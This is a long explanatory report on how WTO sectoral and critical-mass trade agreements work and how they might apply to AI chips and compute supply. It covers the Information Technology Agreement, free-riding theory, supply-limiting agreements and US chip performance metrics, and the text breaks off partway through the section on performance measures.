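# Sector-wide trade agreements covering AI compute and chip supply

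## What a sector-wide trade agreement is and how AI chips reach their users

A sector-wide trade agreement, or sectoral agreement, sets common terms for trade in only one group of products, such as medicines or computer hardware. Governments have negotiated most of these agreements within the World Trade Organization (WTO) and its predecessor, mainly to remove import duties. The WTO has 166 members, including countries and customs territories, which together account for 98 per cent of world trade (Grieger 2024, *The WTO's negotiating function*). A sectoral agreement could in principle also cover AI chips, the processors built for training and running AI models in data centres, and the computing power ("compute") they supply. How it would work depends on long-standing rules about customs duties and on the route a chip takes from its designer to its user.

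### Tariff ceilings and the most-favoured-nation rule

Each WTO member has a schedule, a binding list of the highest import duty it may charge on each product. This ceiling is called the bound tariff. The duty a member actually charges, the applied tariff, is often much lower. *Understanding import tariffs under WTO law* (Grieger, 2025) gives India's average bound tariff on non-agricultural goods in 2022 as 36.0 per cent and its average applied tariff as 14.7 per cent. India could therefore have more than doubled its average duty without exceeding its ceilings. The United States, with averages of 3.2 and 3.1 per cent, had almost no room to raise its duties.

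Suppose a country has a tariff ceiling of 30 per cent on imported processors and charges 10 per cent. It may raise the tariff to 30 per cent at any time, but to charge 35 per cent it would have to reopen negotiations and compensate its trading partners. If it then agrees with one large supplier to charge only 5 per cent, the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule means it must charge the same on processors from every other WTO member, including those that offered nothing in return. If it also writes the 5 per cent into its schedule, 5 per cent becomes the new ceiling. According to the WTO's handbook on reading schedules, any member, not only the original negotiating partner, may then bring a complaint if a later government charges more.

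The MFN rule has exceptions. A group of countries may form a free-trade area and charge each other lower duties than they charge outsiders, but only if the arrangement covers "substantially all the trade" among them. A free-trade area for chips alone would fail that test, which is one reason sectoral deals take the form they do. Rich countries may also give developing countries lower duties without asking for the same in return. A government can also invoke national security, as the United States did when it raised steel and aluminium duties in 2018. A WTO panel rejected that defence in the case that China brought, but the United States appealed to an appeals body that can no longer hear cases, so the ruling has had no effect.

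A sector-wide agreement on chips works only if customs officers agree on what a processor is. They classify goods by the Harmonized System (HS), a set of product codes developed by the World Customs Organization, which came into force on 1 January 1988 (WTO, 2021). The first six digits are the same for all users, and countries add further digits of their own. The WTO's *Bound Tariffs and Other Commitments* database lists members' tariff ceilings at eight digits or more.

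The codes leave room for disagreement even among countries that agree to free trade in the same product. *Tariff Cuts, Policy Uncertainty, and the Force of Many* (Chochua and Iodice, 2026) describes how this happened when a group of WTO members agreed to free trade in the polishing pads that chipmakers use on silicon wafers. The United States coded the pads by function, as parts of chipmaking machines, while the European Union and China coded them by material, as technical textiles. Canada cut its duty under both codes.

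### Agreements for all, for members only, and for a critical mass

Some WTO agreements bind every member, and a government that joins must accept all of them. New ones need every member's consent, which has made them rare. Grieger counts two in the WTO's first three decades, one on customs procedures (2013) and a partial one on fishing subsidies (2022). When ministers met in Abu Dhabi in 2024 to extend the fishing agreement, India alone blocked the text.

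Other agreements, which trade lawyers call plurilateral, bind only the countries that sign them. Some also limit their benefits to the signatories. Under the Government Procurement Agreement, for instance, governments open public contracts to one another's firms but have no obligation to firms from elsewhere. Such an agreement departs from the MFN rule, so the whole WTO membership has to approve it. A policy paper from the Global Solutions Initiative cites the clause of the WTO's founding treaty under which ministers may add such an agreement "exclusively by consensus". A single member can therefore keep an agreement out of the WTO, even one it would never have joined.

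A critical-mass agreement avoids that veto by giving the benefits to everyone. A group of countries agrees on a list of products, each writes the lower duty into its own schedule, and the MFN rule extends the cut to all other members. Outsiders have little to object to, since they gain access to new markets without cutting their own duties. The weakness of this design is that it allows free riding. If the participants buy 90 per cent of the world's imports of a product, an exporter in a country outside the deal can sell duty-free into all of those markets while its own government keeps taxing imports. Participants keep this tolerable by making the deal conditional on covering enough of the trade. Adlung and Mamdouh (2017) put the usual benchmark at a market share of some 80 per cent or more, and call it "quite challenging". Their main example for goods is the Information Technology Agreement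 (ITA) of 1996, which removed duties on a list of computer and electronics products, including chips.

Countries that reach the critical mass can still fail to agree on a deal, and a deal's share of world trade can later fall below it. The countries that began talks on environmental goods in 2014 accounted for almost 90 per cent of trade in these goods. They gave up in December 2016, partly because they could not agree on what counted as an environmental good. China wanted to include bicycles, but the EU and the United States, which had duties in place against cheap Chinese bicycles, did not. The agreement on pharmaceutical products covered 90 per cent of world trade in 1994 but only 65 per cent by 2016. Over that period, India and China became large producers without joining the agreement.

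India, Namibia and South Africa oppose all plurilateral agreements, even open ones, as a way around the principle that WTO members make rules together. Hoekman and Mavroidis (2025), however, argue in *Plurilateral agreements, multilateralism and economic development* that such agreements may work better than universal rules when countries differ in their willingness and ability to regulate. Either way, the consensus requirement means that a tariff deal on chips would almost have to take the critical-mass form.

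### From chip design to the rented server

No country makes an AI chip from start to finish. The World Semiconductor Council (2026), which brings together the chip industry associations of China, Taiwan, Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States, notes that governments themselves accept that no single region can replicate the whole supply chain. (Taiwan appears in its statement, as in WTO documents, under the name Chinese Taipei.)

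The chain starts with design, where American companies lead. Nvidia and AMD sell their chips to anyone who can lawfully buy them, while Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres. Huawei is the main designer in China. Most of these firms own no chip factory and send the finished design to a manufacturer as a data file. The Council worries that governments will now tax the design data its members send across borders. WTO members had long promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, but the promise lapsed after their ministers failed to renew it in March 2026.

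The manufacturer uses light to print the design, layer by layer, onto discs of silicon called wafers. The lithography machines that do this may be the tightest bottleneck in the supply chain. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the type that prints the finest patterns, and it depends on optics from Germany. Japanese firms make machines for coarser patterns. Much of the other factory equipment, for depositing, etching and inspecting the layers, comes from the United States and Japan.

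The most advanced chips are made mostly by TSMC in Taiwan and, to a lesser extent, by Samsung in South Korea. TSMC also makes chips in Arizona. In China, SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips on older lithography machines, because ASML is not allowed to sell SMIC the newest ones.

Without fast memory, a processor would be idle most of the time because data would reach it too slowly. Manufacturers therefore surround it with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. The main makers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit, also happens largely in Taiwan. Taiwanese contract manufacturers then build the units into servers at factories in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere.

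The servers go to data centres, which are very unevenly spread. According to the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025*, China, the European Union and the United States host most of the data centres that can train and run AI models, while Africa, Latin America and parts of Central Asia have few or none. Even a small site, with 5 megawatts of power, costs more than 100 million US dollars and takes over a year to build. AI hardware also needs unusual amounts of electricity in a small space. In a case study in the same report, the head of iXAfrica, a company building a data centre near Nairobi's airport, says a rack of AI servers needs up to 50 kilowatts, compared with 3 to 5 for a standard rack.

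Many users rent time on chips from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Alibaba, and reach them over a network. A developer in Nairobi can train a model on processors in Frankfurt without anything passing through customs, so the tariff schedules do not apply. A separate WTO agreement covers services, and members have promised much less under it. The WTO finds that in the service sectors that use AI most, including cloud services, 20 per cent of members have made full commitments to open their markets and 23 per cent have made partial ones.

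The same computing power may thus cross borders as a lithography machine, a wafer, a stack of memory, a server and finally a service. An agreement that covers only one of these forms leaves trade in the others outside its rules.

### Why compute is a candidate for international rules

AI developers need data, software techniques and chips. Data and techniques can be sent abroad electronically, but chips are physical objects that must be shipped, installed and cooled, and inspectors can count them. Few firms can make them, so a rule that binds a handful of governments can cover most of the supply.

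Developers also need chips in bulk, at least for training the most capable models. The usual measure of a training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the chips carry out. An H100, an Nvidia chip that came out in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second on paper. If it manages 40 per cent of that in practice, 10,000 of them running for 100 days carry out

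10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

A single H100 would take more than 2,700 years to do the same job. To finish this decade, a developer has to gather thousands of chips or rent them from someone who has. Large clusters are hard to hide because they draw so much power.

The case is weaker for what happens after training. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with a small security processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip has been doing. They say the number of chips a cheat would have to tamper with depends heavily on the cheat's aim. Breaking rules on developing new models would take a large number. Adapting or running an existing model against the rules might take only a few, and smuggling a powerful model out of the system might take one. They accept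 that malicious actors could probably still get small amounts of unregistered compute, but doubt that this would prevent control of the most powerful models.

That seems right as long as the most dangerous models are also the ones that need the most chips, which may not remain true. The WTO report describes cheaper training methods as developing quickly, and some developers already publish their models for anyone to download and adapt. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, inspectors will have to find ever smaller collections of chips.

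### Freer trade or limits on supply

Governments could use an agreement on chips to cut tariffs, which would make chips cheaper and spread them more widely. They could instead use one to restrict the export or transfer of chips, to keep them from certain states or uses.

Critical mass matters for different reasons in agreements to cut tariffs and agreements to restrict supply. When countries cut tariffs together, an outsider benefits for free but does the participants little harm. When they restrict supply, an outsider that can make the chips, or has a stock to resell, may sell to the buyers the participants refuse. Critical mass is then measured as a share of supply, and the absence of a single producer may be enough to defeat the agreement. The MFN rule, which spreads the benefits of a tariff cut, also applies to export regulations, as Japan's trade ministry, METI, points out. A country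 that sells chips freely to some WTO members and refuses others therefore needs a legal exception.

The WTO's *Sectoral negotiations* register lists 108 procedures by which members have written sectoral deals into their schedules, covering medicines, spirits, IT products and other goods. Of these, 105 have completed certification. The Information Technology Agreement (ITA) has operated since 1997, and in 2015 some of its participants added 201 products to its list.

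There is no comparable treaty limiting AI chips. Aarne and Petrie outline an international body that would oversee production and keep a register of chip factories, chips and data centres, but nobody has set one up. The controls now in force are national. The United States began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the terms several times since, and the Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of chipmaking equipment under their own rules.

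## Deciding which countries must take part

Before a critical-mass agreement can start, its negotiators must decide what share of trade it has to cover and which countries it cannot do without. WTO law sets no minimum share. *A 'Critical Mass' Approach to Negotiations in the WTO* (Adeyemi, 2021) collects trade scholars' answers. Vickers suggests 80 to 90 per cent of world trade in the product. Hufbauer and Schott say the usual practice is 90 per cent or more, but would accept "substantial coverage" of world trade or production. Patrick Low thinks a critical mass "defines itself", meaning that it exists once enough countries are willing to go ahead. Negotiators' practice comes closest to Low's answer.

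### A procedure from Canada and the United States

In April 2005 Canada and the United States circulated a two-page guide for other WTO members, *How to create a Critical Mass Sectoral Initiative*. Both governments wanted sectoral deals to come out of the Doha Round, a broad WTO negotiation under way since 2001.

Under the procedure Canada and the United States describe, interested governments first draft a general definition of the sector and find the customs codes that match it. They then list each WTO member's share of world trade under those codes. The two countries also advise looking at other data, such as world production, because trade figures alone may not show who the key players are.

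Next, the organisers decide whom to approach. Large traders are the obvious candidates, but the two governments would also include countries that trade little now and could trade more later. The organisers ask the interested countries which others would have to join before they would all cut their duties without fear of major free riders. They choose a percentage only after that conversation, using cumulative shares.

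Suppose five countries account for 36, 24, 14, 12 and 5 per cent of trade in a product, and many small traders share the other 9 per cent. The three largest countries together account for 74 per cent, the four largest for 86 per cent and all five for 91 per cent. The four largest are therefore enough to meet a threshold of 80 per cent, but to meet one of 90 per cent they also need the fifth country or several of the small traders.

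A higher threshold leaves less trade outside the deal but lets more countries block it. At a threshold of 80 per cent, any country with more than 20 per cent of the trade can block the deal alone, and only the two largest countries in the example have that much. At 90 per cent, a share above 10 per cent is enough, so four countries have a veto and can ask for something in return for joining.

The participants then choose a target duty, which may be zero or some common rate, and decide whether to cover all or part of the sector. They can attract hesitant countries by letting them cut duties more slowly or exclude sensitive products. They keep recruiting so that they can still reach the threshold if a key trader stays out. If they fall short anyway, the core group may let the initiative fail, or set a target and keep looking for members. Canada and the United States cite the ITA as the example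 of a group that kept looking.

### How the ITA reached 90 per cent

The WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996) lists 14 founding parties, counting the European Communities as one. The parties, which included the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, accounted for "well over 80 per cent" of world trade in the products. But they agreed to cut duties only if participants with approximately 90 per cent of that trade had accepted by 1 April 1997, and only if everyone was satisfied with the timetable of cuts.

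Two details made the clause workable. First, the WTO Secretariat was to calculate the percentage from the most recent data, which kept the participants from arguing over rival figures. Second, if the total came out "somewhat short" of 90 per cent, each participant could consider whether the countries that had joined made up the bulk of its own trade in these goods. A government whose main trading partners had all joined could then accept 87 or 88 per cent, so a country that delayed joining could not count on being able to block the agreement.

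For a while, it looked as if the Information Technology Agreement would miss its threshold of 90 per cent of trade in the products it covered. *ITP Pact Nets Less Than 90% 'Threshold'* (Raghavan, 1997) reported that technical talks in Geneva closed at the end of January 1997 with a few new members but still less than 90 per cent. Costa Rica and New Zealand had just joined. The US trade representative's office expected Malaysia and Thailand to join by 1 March and noted strong interest from India, Poland and the Czech Republic (Business Standard, 1997). By early March, countries with more than 90 per cent of the trade had submitted detailed commitments (CORDIS, *WTO Information Technology Agreement nears conclusion*, 1997). On 26 March the participants agreed that they had met the condition (WTO, 1997), and the first tariff cuts followed on 1 July. A statement to the Irish parliament that December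 put the coverage at 93 per cent (Oireachtas, 1997).

SUNS (1997), a Geneva trade bulletin, lists seven participants that were allowed to keep duties on a few products after 2000, but not beyond 2005. They included India, Malaysia and Thailand, as well as South Korea and Taiwan, which had signed in Singapore. The founders accepted these delays and got nearly all the trade into the agreement.

### Free riding in theory and in tariff data

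The ITA's founders could have cut their duties in December 1996, when participants already accounted for more than 80 per cent of the trade. They waited because they wanted fewer free riders. Objections to free riding are older than the WTO. In 1787 John Jay told the US Congress that the Dutch could not claim, without giving anything in return, a trade privilege that France had obtained "at a great price".

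Ludema and Mayda (2005), in *Do Countries Free Ride on MFN?*, quote Jay and then test how much free riding matters. There were reasons to doubt that it matters much. Negotiators can define a product so narrowly that only one country sells it. For example, a German-Swiss treaty of 1904 lowered the duty on dapple mountain cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level. An outsider that gains from one country's tariff cut may also lose from the other country's cut, for instance if that cut raises the world price of something the outsider imports. And a country that stays away may cause the talks to break down, leaving no tariff cuts for it to benefit from.

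The model has one importing country and several exporters of a single product. The importer lowers its tariff in return for payments, which represent the concessions made in a real negotiation. Nobody can force an exporter to pay, and all exporters face the same tariff. An exporter that withdraws saves its payment, but the remaining countries ignore its gains when they bargain, so they agree on a higher tariff. A country with 40 per cent of the market loses a lot by withdrawing, because its absence raises the tariff noticeably and it faces that tariff on large sales. A country with 4 per cent hardly affects the tariff and sells little. The loss from withdrawing grows roughly with the square of market share, so the first country loses about a hundred times as much as the second.

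Large exporters therefore take part and small ones free ride. This fits how trade negotiators have long bargained over each tariff, mainly with the "principal suppliers" of the product. It also implies that tariffs should be lower where a few countries dominate exports, a prediction Ludema and Mayda could check. They measured dominance with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 0.5 for two exporters with half the market each, and 0.1 for ten with a tenth each.

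American tariffs in 1983 and from 1989 to 1999 were indeed lower on products with more concentrated exporters. The 1983 data showed no such link for non-tariff barriers. Many of these barriers are exempt from the MFN rule, so free riding is a more convincing explanation than some other feature of concentrated industries. *Do Terms-of-Trade Effects Matter for Trade Agreements?* (Ludema and Mayda, 2010) found further support in data from more than 30 WTO countries. It estimated that WTO negotiations had lowered these countries' average tariff by about 20 per cent compared with a world without cooperation.

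Few countries export advanced chips, so on this theory free riding should be a mild problem for a deal that cuts chip tariffs. The theory does not say what percentage to ask for. Chochua and Iodice have tried to estimate one from the 2015 expansion of the ITA, in which the number of countries that freed trade in a product varied with how customs authorities had coded it. They separate the effect of acting together from the effect of a member's own tariff cuts. In their preferred estimate, the joint effect on access to a member's market is

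−0.129 + 0.254 × ln(1 + S),

where S is the share of world imports of the product that the participating countries buy. The expression is zero when S is about 0.66. Below two-thirds of world imports, acting together adds nothing to what each country achieves by itself, and above it the gains grow with every new member.

Chochua and Iodice conclude that the customary 80 per cent threshold has no economic basis and is higher than it needs to be. Their result deserves some caution because participants in the expansion usually accounted for more than 80 per cent of imports, so the data contain few cases near the estimated threshold of two-thirds. The estimate also concerns when joint tariff cuts increase trade, not when governments will tolerate free riders. The ITA's founders, for example, would have easily met the two-thirds threshold in Singapore, but they still insisted on 90 per cent.

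In *Plurilateral Trade Agreements*, Chochua, Lake and Willman (2026) use a theoretical model to find that sectoral deals can still lower tariffs after free riding has stopped free-trade areas from spreading. The model has only three countries, which limits what can be learned from it about thresholds, but it supports the view, which they trace to Hoekman and Mavroidis among others, that such deals work as clubs open to latecomers.

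### Four conditions and two failures

Adeyemi studied the ITA and the WTO's agreements on telecommunications and financial services, and concluded that the method works only when four conditions are all met. First, the deal must offer enough benefit to make a critical mass possible. Second, there must be a "champion", a country with enough weight in the sector to press others into serious commitments, if necessary by threatening to close its market. Third, the resulting group must have both economic weight and legitimacy, which in the WTO means that the talks are open to everyone and the members are not all rich countries. Fourth, free riding must be too small to matter.

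In the Doha Round, countries disagreed about whether it was acceptable to use pressure to form a critical mass. *Differences remain after week of NAMA talks* (Raja, 2006) reports that members were discussing ten sectors by March 2006, including cars, chemicals, fish and jewellery. The chemicals group had 25 members, 15 of them developing countries. For bicycles and sports equipment, members had not yet agreed on product lists, target duties or the level of critical mass.

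By December 2008 the talks on industrial tariffs had produced an almost complete text, the WTO's *Fourth Revision of Draft Modalities for Non-Agricultural Market Access* (2008). Its main paragraph on sectoral deals was still in square brackets, which mark language that WTO members have not accepted. Under that paragraph, participation was "on a non-mandatory basis". The paragraph also stated that, for some members, sectoral deals with a critical mass would help to balance the results of the whole negotiation, and it listed countries that had agreed to negotiate the terms of such deals "with a view to making them viable".

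The chairman, Luzius Wasescha, explained the dispute in his covering note. Some members would not finalise the general tariff cuts unless the others committed to negotiating an agreed list of sectors and joining the resulting agreements. The others objected. Wasescha asked how members could define such a commitment "without altering the non-mandatory character of these negotiations", and reported that they were far from a consensus.

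Both sides had a point. A deal that must cover 90 per cent of the trade cannot go ahead without a country that has 15 per cent, so that country's participation is voluntary only if the others are prepared to let the deal fail. The proponents made refusal harder by tying the sector deals to the rest of the round, since a country that declined to join a deal on chemicals might also be blamed for the loss of the general tariff cuts.

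The draft included a sensible way to handle the problem of who commits first. Members would enter their sectoral cuts conditionally in their draft schedules, review everyone's offers together, and make the cuts firm only in sectors that had reached critical mass. The round stalled before members could use this procedure, and they suspended the talks indefinitely after their ministers met in Nairobi in 2015.

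The Environmental Goods Agreement failed for nearly the opposite reason. Its participants had joined willingly and already had a critical mass. Seventeen WTO members, counting the EU as one, came to Geneva in December 2016 to finish a list of some 300 products. On the last day, China submitted its own list, which was far from the positions the others were converging on, according to Inside Trade's *Key lawmaker, EU and industry all blame China for torpedoing EGA deal* (2016). The EU's trade commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, blamed China for the collapse, according to NDTV's *EU Blames China For World Trade Organisation Environmental Trade Talks Collapse* (2016).

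These accounts come from China's opponents in the talks. The EU had refused to give way on bicycles, which the European bicycle makers' association, CONEBI (2016), welcomed. China was not the only source of trouble. Canada and New Zealand disagreed with Japan and Taiwan over timber (Fox News, 2016), and Donald Trump's election the month before had made it doubtful that the United States would ratify any agreement. The negotiators left without setting a date to meet again.

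*Environmental Goods Agreement*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the participants' average duty on an earlier list of environmental goods was only about 0.5 per cent, so they had little to offer one another. Brazil and India had higher duties but stayed out because they feared a surge of cheap imports. A group can thus account for nearly all the trade in a product while leaving out the countries whose tariffs are most worth removing. Once China's share was part of the total, the others could not easily go on without it, because a very large exporter would then have benefited from their tariff cuts without making its own.

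### Counting supply instead of trade

An agreement to withhold AI chips needs a different way of counting the countries that must take part, because a country outside the agreement that can make the chips may sell them to the buyers the participants refuse. Tighter restrictions raise the price those buyers will pay, and so increase what the outside country can earn by supplying them.

Trade shares are a poor guide to which countries must take part. A country that makes chips only for its own data centres has no share of exports, yet it may be the most important supplier. Trade statistics also give weight to ports and assembly sites that could not make a chip by themselves. Treaties can use other measures. For example, the rule for when the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals would take effect was based on shares of world consumption. For chips, the natural measure is production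 capacity in units of computing power, because counting chips would give weak and strong processors equal weight.

Even a high share of production may be too little, as a hypothetical example shows. No international register records AI chip output by country, so the numbers here are round assumptions to show the method, not estimates. Suppose the world produces 100 units of AI computing power a year: 80 in Taiwan, 8 in South Korea, 4 in the United States and 8 in China. If the first three join, the cumulative share rises from 80 to 88 to 92 per cent, which would have satisfied the founders of the ITA.

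Suppose Chinese buyers used to get 20 units a year, 12 from the participants and 8 from Chinese factories. The participants now sell their 12 units elsewhere. China responds by doubling its output, and later doubles it again.

| China's output (units a year) | Participants' share of world output | Chinese buyers' supply compared with before the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 40% |
| 16 | 85% | 80% |
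| 32 | 74% | 160% |

After China first doubles its output, the participants still produce 85 per cent of the world's AI computing power, well above the usual benchmark for a tariff deal. But the shortage they set out to create has shrunk from 60 per cent to 20 per cent, and the second doubling ends it. If the participants had doubled their own output at the same time, their share would have stayed at 92 per cent, but Chinese buyers would still have had 16 units. Those buyers would have fallen further behind the rest of the world, which may be what the participants want. If the aim is to prevent training runs above a certain size, however, the participants need to limit the total computing power Chinese buyers have, which can grow even when the participants' share stays constant.

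The necessary share also rises as the refused buyers' demand falls. If those buyers want 20 units, keeping them to less than half of what they want means leaving fewer than 10 units outside the agreement, so the participants need a share of just over 90 per cent. If the buyers want only 5 units, the limit is 2.5 units and the necessary share rises to just over 97.5 per cent.

An outsider cannot double its output at will, though, because every AI chip needs inputs from several countries. Suppose China builds factories for 16 units but can find memory for only 10. It can then finish only 10 units, and the spare processors go unused until it finds more memory. The scarcest input limits output, so the participants' share of final production matters less than whether they control an input that outsiders cannot replace.

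By that test, the key countries are the Netherlands, which supplies all of the most advanced lithography machines; South Korea and the United States, for memory; and Taiwan, for fabrication. A supply-limiting agreement without the Netherlands would leave out the input that is hardest to replace, though a tariff negotiator would be unlikely to think of the country as key to AI chips.

Control of an input has limits too. Even if the Dutch government blocks new sales, SMIC can keep making Huawei's chips on the older machines it already has. A monopoly on the best equipment may limit the quality and cost-effectiveness of an outsider's chips without limiting their number. Memory stockpiled before an agreement would also help outsiders keep producing chips until it ran out. Negotiators should therefore ask how much computing power outsiders could produce each year without help from any participant,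 and how quickly that amount could grow. The Canadian and American advice to include countries with future potential is even more important here than in a tariff deal.

Such an agreement could be written to take effect only when named producers of each scarce input had joined, instead of when members reached a single percentage of trade. This would give the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan the same veto that a 90 per cent clause gives any country with more than a tenth of the trade. They would have reason to bargain with it, because their companies would lose the sales. Adeyemi asks whether an agreement that limits what countries do can reach a critical mass, since it lacks the usual inducement of access to new markets. For chips, the inducement would have to be something else, such as shared security or compensation for lost sales, and the champion would have to be willing to pay for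 it.

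## Defining which chips and equipment are covered

Negotiators cannot work out each country's share of trade or supply until they have a list of products. They can identify the products by customs code, as tariff agreements mostly do, or by performance. Export controls on AI chips use performance because governments impose them to limit what buyers can do with the chips.

### Codes and descriptions in the Information Technology Agreement

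The 1996 WTO declaration that established the ITA contains two product lists. The first, Attachment A, lists goods by HS code. Its first section covers electronic goods and components, including computers under heading 8471 and integrated circuits under 8542. Its second section covers machines for making and testing chips. Where participants wanted to remove duties on only some of the goods under a code, they wrote "ex" before the code and described those goods. For example, the entry "ex 8472 90" covers cash machines but not the other office machines under that code.

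Such descriptions can be very exact. A microphone qualifies under "ex 8518 10" only if it is for telecommunications, has a frequency range of 300 to 3,400 hertz, and is no more than 10 millimetres wide and 3 millimetres high.

Attachment B describes products in words and covers them "wherever they are classified in the HS". It includes flat panel displays, network equipment and set-top boxes with internet access. It also defines a computer as a machine that stores its program and the data the program needs, lets users program it freely, does the arithmetic they specify, and can change what it does during a run without human help. AI servers and laptops both fit this definition.

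Each participant has to write both lists into its own tariff schedule. For Attachment A, it creates new subdivisions where it needs them. For Attachment B, it adds an annex listing the codes it will use for each product. Countries can therefore agree to cover a product under Attachment B before they agree on its code, but they may then code it differently, as later happened with the polishing pads used by chipmakers.

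The participants had to meet by 30 September 1997 to discuss these differences in classification, starting with Attachment B, and to aim for a common code where appropriate. If they still disagreed, they would consider asking the World Customs Organization to update the HS or settle how to interpret it. The clause does not oblige a country to give up its own classification.

Under a separate review clause for new technology, participants meet periodically and decide by consensus whether to add products. A list of IT products becomes outdated quickly. The 1996 list, for example, covers word-processing machines, telephone answering machines, pagers and Zip drives.

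### How participants drew up the 2015 list

The ITA's participants did not expand the list until 2015. Some had concluded in May 2012, on the agreement's 15th anniversary, that it had not kept up with technology, according to the WTO's *The Expansion of Trade in Information Technology Products* (2015). Progress then depended heavily on the United States and China. The US Trade Representative's *Joint Statement Trade Ministers* (2015) credits guidance from Presidents Obama and Xi in June 2013, progress between the two sides in Qingdao in May 2014, and a consensus the presidents announced in Beijing that November.

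The participants settled on 201 products on 24 July 2015. Each then submitted a draft schedule for the others to review, and on 16 December they announced in Nairobi that the talks had ended. The 24 participants represented 53 WTO members, counting each EU country separately. The original ITA had more than 70 signatories by then, and some of them, including India, stayed out. By making a separate agreement, the 24 avoided needing the consent of every ITA participant, which the review clause would have required.

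The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2016) reproduces the list, which identifies 191 products by code and describes ten in words. The products include magnetic resonance scanners, video game consoles and telecommunications satellites. For AI hardware, the main entries are 8542 31 (processors and controllers), 8542 32 (memories) and heading 8486 (machines for making chips). None of these is marked "ex", which would limit coverage to part of the code, so they cover the cheapest products as well as the most powerful.

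One of the ten described products is the multi-component integrated circuit, which combines chips with parts such as sensors, capacitors or resistors in a single body. Its definition takes up most of a page. An AI chip is also a package of several parts, so a definition in words will have to specify just as carefully where the chip ends and the circuit board begins.

### Disputes over what a list covers

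In 2008 the United States, Japan and Taiwan complained to the WTO that the EU was charging duties of up to 14 per cent on three kinds of product that should have been duty-free under the Information Technology Agreement (ITA): flat-panel computer monitors, set-top boxes, and printers that can also scan, copy or fax. *Panel Report on EC–IT Products* (Conconi and Howse, 2012) explains that each combined functions that used to belong to separate devices. The EU argued that a monitor on which people can watch videos is closer to a television, which it had insisted on excluding from the ITA to protect Dutch and French manufacturers. It also argued that new multifunction products should become duty-free only after a review of the list. The complainants replied that this would soon make the ITA obsolete. Susan Schwab, then the US trade representative, said very few products would qualify if the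 agreement covered only the technology of 1996.

A WTO panel ruled against the EU in August 2010. It held that the ITA's commitments had to be interpreted dynamically, because the agreement used generic terms that covered a wide range of technologies and the products changed so fast. The EU did not appeal. Conconi and Howse welcome the ruling, which they think establishes that goods developed from those on the 1996 list should also trade freely. That may be too broad a reading of a decision on three products. The 2015 negotiators put one entry for multifunction printers (8443 31) and another that covers set-top boxes (8528 71) on their list, rather than relying on the panel's reasoning.

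India's dispute arose from a change in the codes. When India updated its schedule to the 2007 edition of the HS, the new version set a zero duty on mobile phones and other telecommunications goods. According to Mondaq's *India's Customs Duties on ICT Products Violative of WTO Commitments*, India later asked to correct the schedule, saying that 15 of the products had never been part of the ITA, but other members objected and it was not changed. From 2014 India charged duties of 7.5 to 20 per cent on such goods. The EU, Japan and Taiwan brought complaints in 2019. The EU's complaint covered integrated circuits as well as phones, according to TelecomLead's *India to appeal against WTO panel ruling on mobile product tariffs*.

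India's argument had some basis, because the 1996 list does not mention mobile phones by name, although it does include "transmission apparatus incorporating reception apparatus", which describes one reasonably well. The panel found that India's legal obligation came from its own schedule and that the ITA did not limit it, DIGITIMES reported, so it did not need to decide what the ITA covered. India had therefore broken its commitments on phones, base stations and several other products. India appealed against the ruling in the EU's case in December 2023, as VATupdate's *India appeals second panel report in dispute regarding Indian tech tariffs* (2023) noted. The appeal left the case unresolved because there was no working appeals body to hear it.

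A routine update of customs codes can change a government's obligations under a chip agreement, or at least cause a dispute about them. Governments joining such an agreement need to check each conversion to new codes against the original list before it becomes binding.

Some disagreements over classification have lasted through several editions of the HS. In May 2025, almost 28 years after the deadline for the first meeting on classification, participants still had no common codes for 22 products, including flat panel displays and network equipment. The WTO's *Members seek to broaden ITA participation, examine links with AI and e-commerce* reports that the Secretariat had drafted guidance, on its own responsibility, for classifying them under the 2022 edition and had asked the World Customs Organization for comments. In November, participants agreed on a new roadmap for the problem, which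 the WTO's *ITA Committee holds thematic session highlighting ITA's role in digital transformation* calls a "long-standing issue", and tentatively scheduled their next formal meeting for April 2026.

When countries disagree about how to classify a product under a tariff-cutting agreement, the usual result is that somebody pays a duty they did not owe. Under a supply-limiting agreement, one country's customs service might treat a restricted product as an ordinary one and let it leave without a licence. Negotiators who want to limit supply therefore need a definition that depends less on how each country classifies products.

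### Measuring a chip's performance

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the US export-control list, which defines the chips and computers it covers. Entry 3A090 covers powerful chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers, circuit assemblies and components that contain them. Some servers belong under other entries, for example because they use encryption. Those that also contain a 3A090 chip carry the suffix ".z" and face the same restrictions, so a seller cannot avoid the restrictions by choosing a different entry.

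The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can in theory carry out each second. In one such operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, hence the factor of 2. Because chipmakers' data sheets already count this way, it is usually enough to multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so

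TPP = 990 × 16 = 15,840, or about 15,800.

The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as great, so the score is the same. If the scores differ, the highest one is used. Data sheets can be misleading because Nvidia also advertises a speed of almost 2,000 trillion calculations per second for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers. The US definition uses the lower speed, for calculations without skipping.

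The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing dies in square millimetres. Only dies with three-dimensional transistors count towards the area, which in practice means those made on processes of about 16 nanometres and below. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,840 ÷ 814, or about 19.5.

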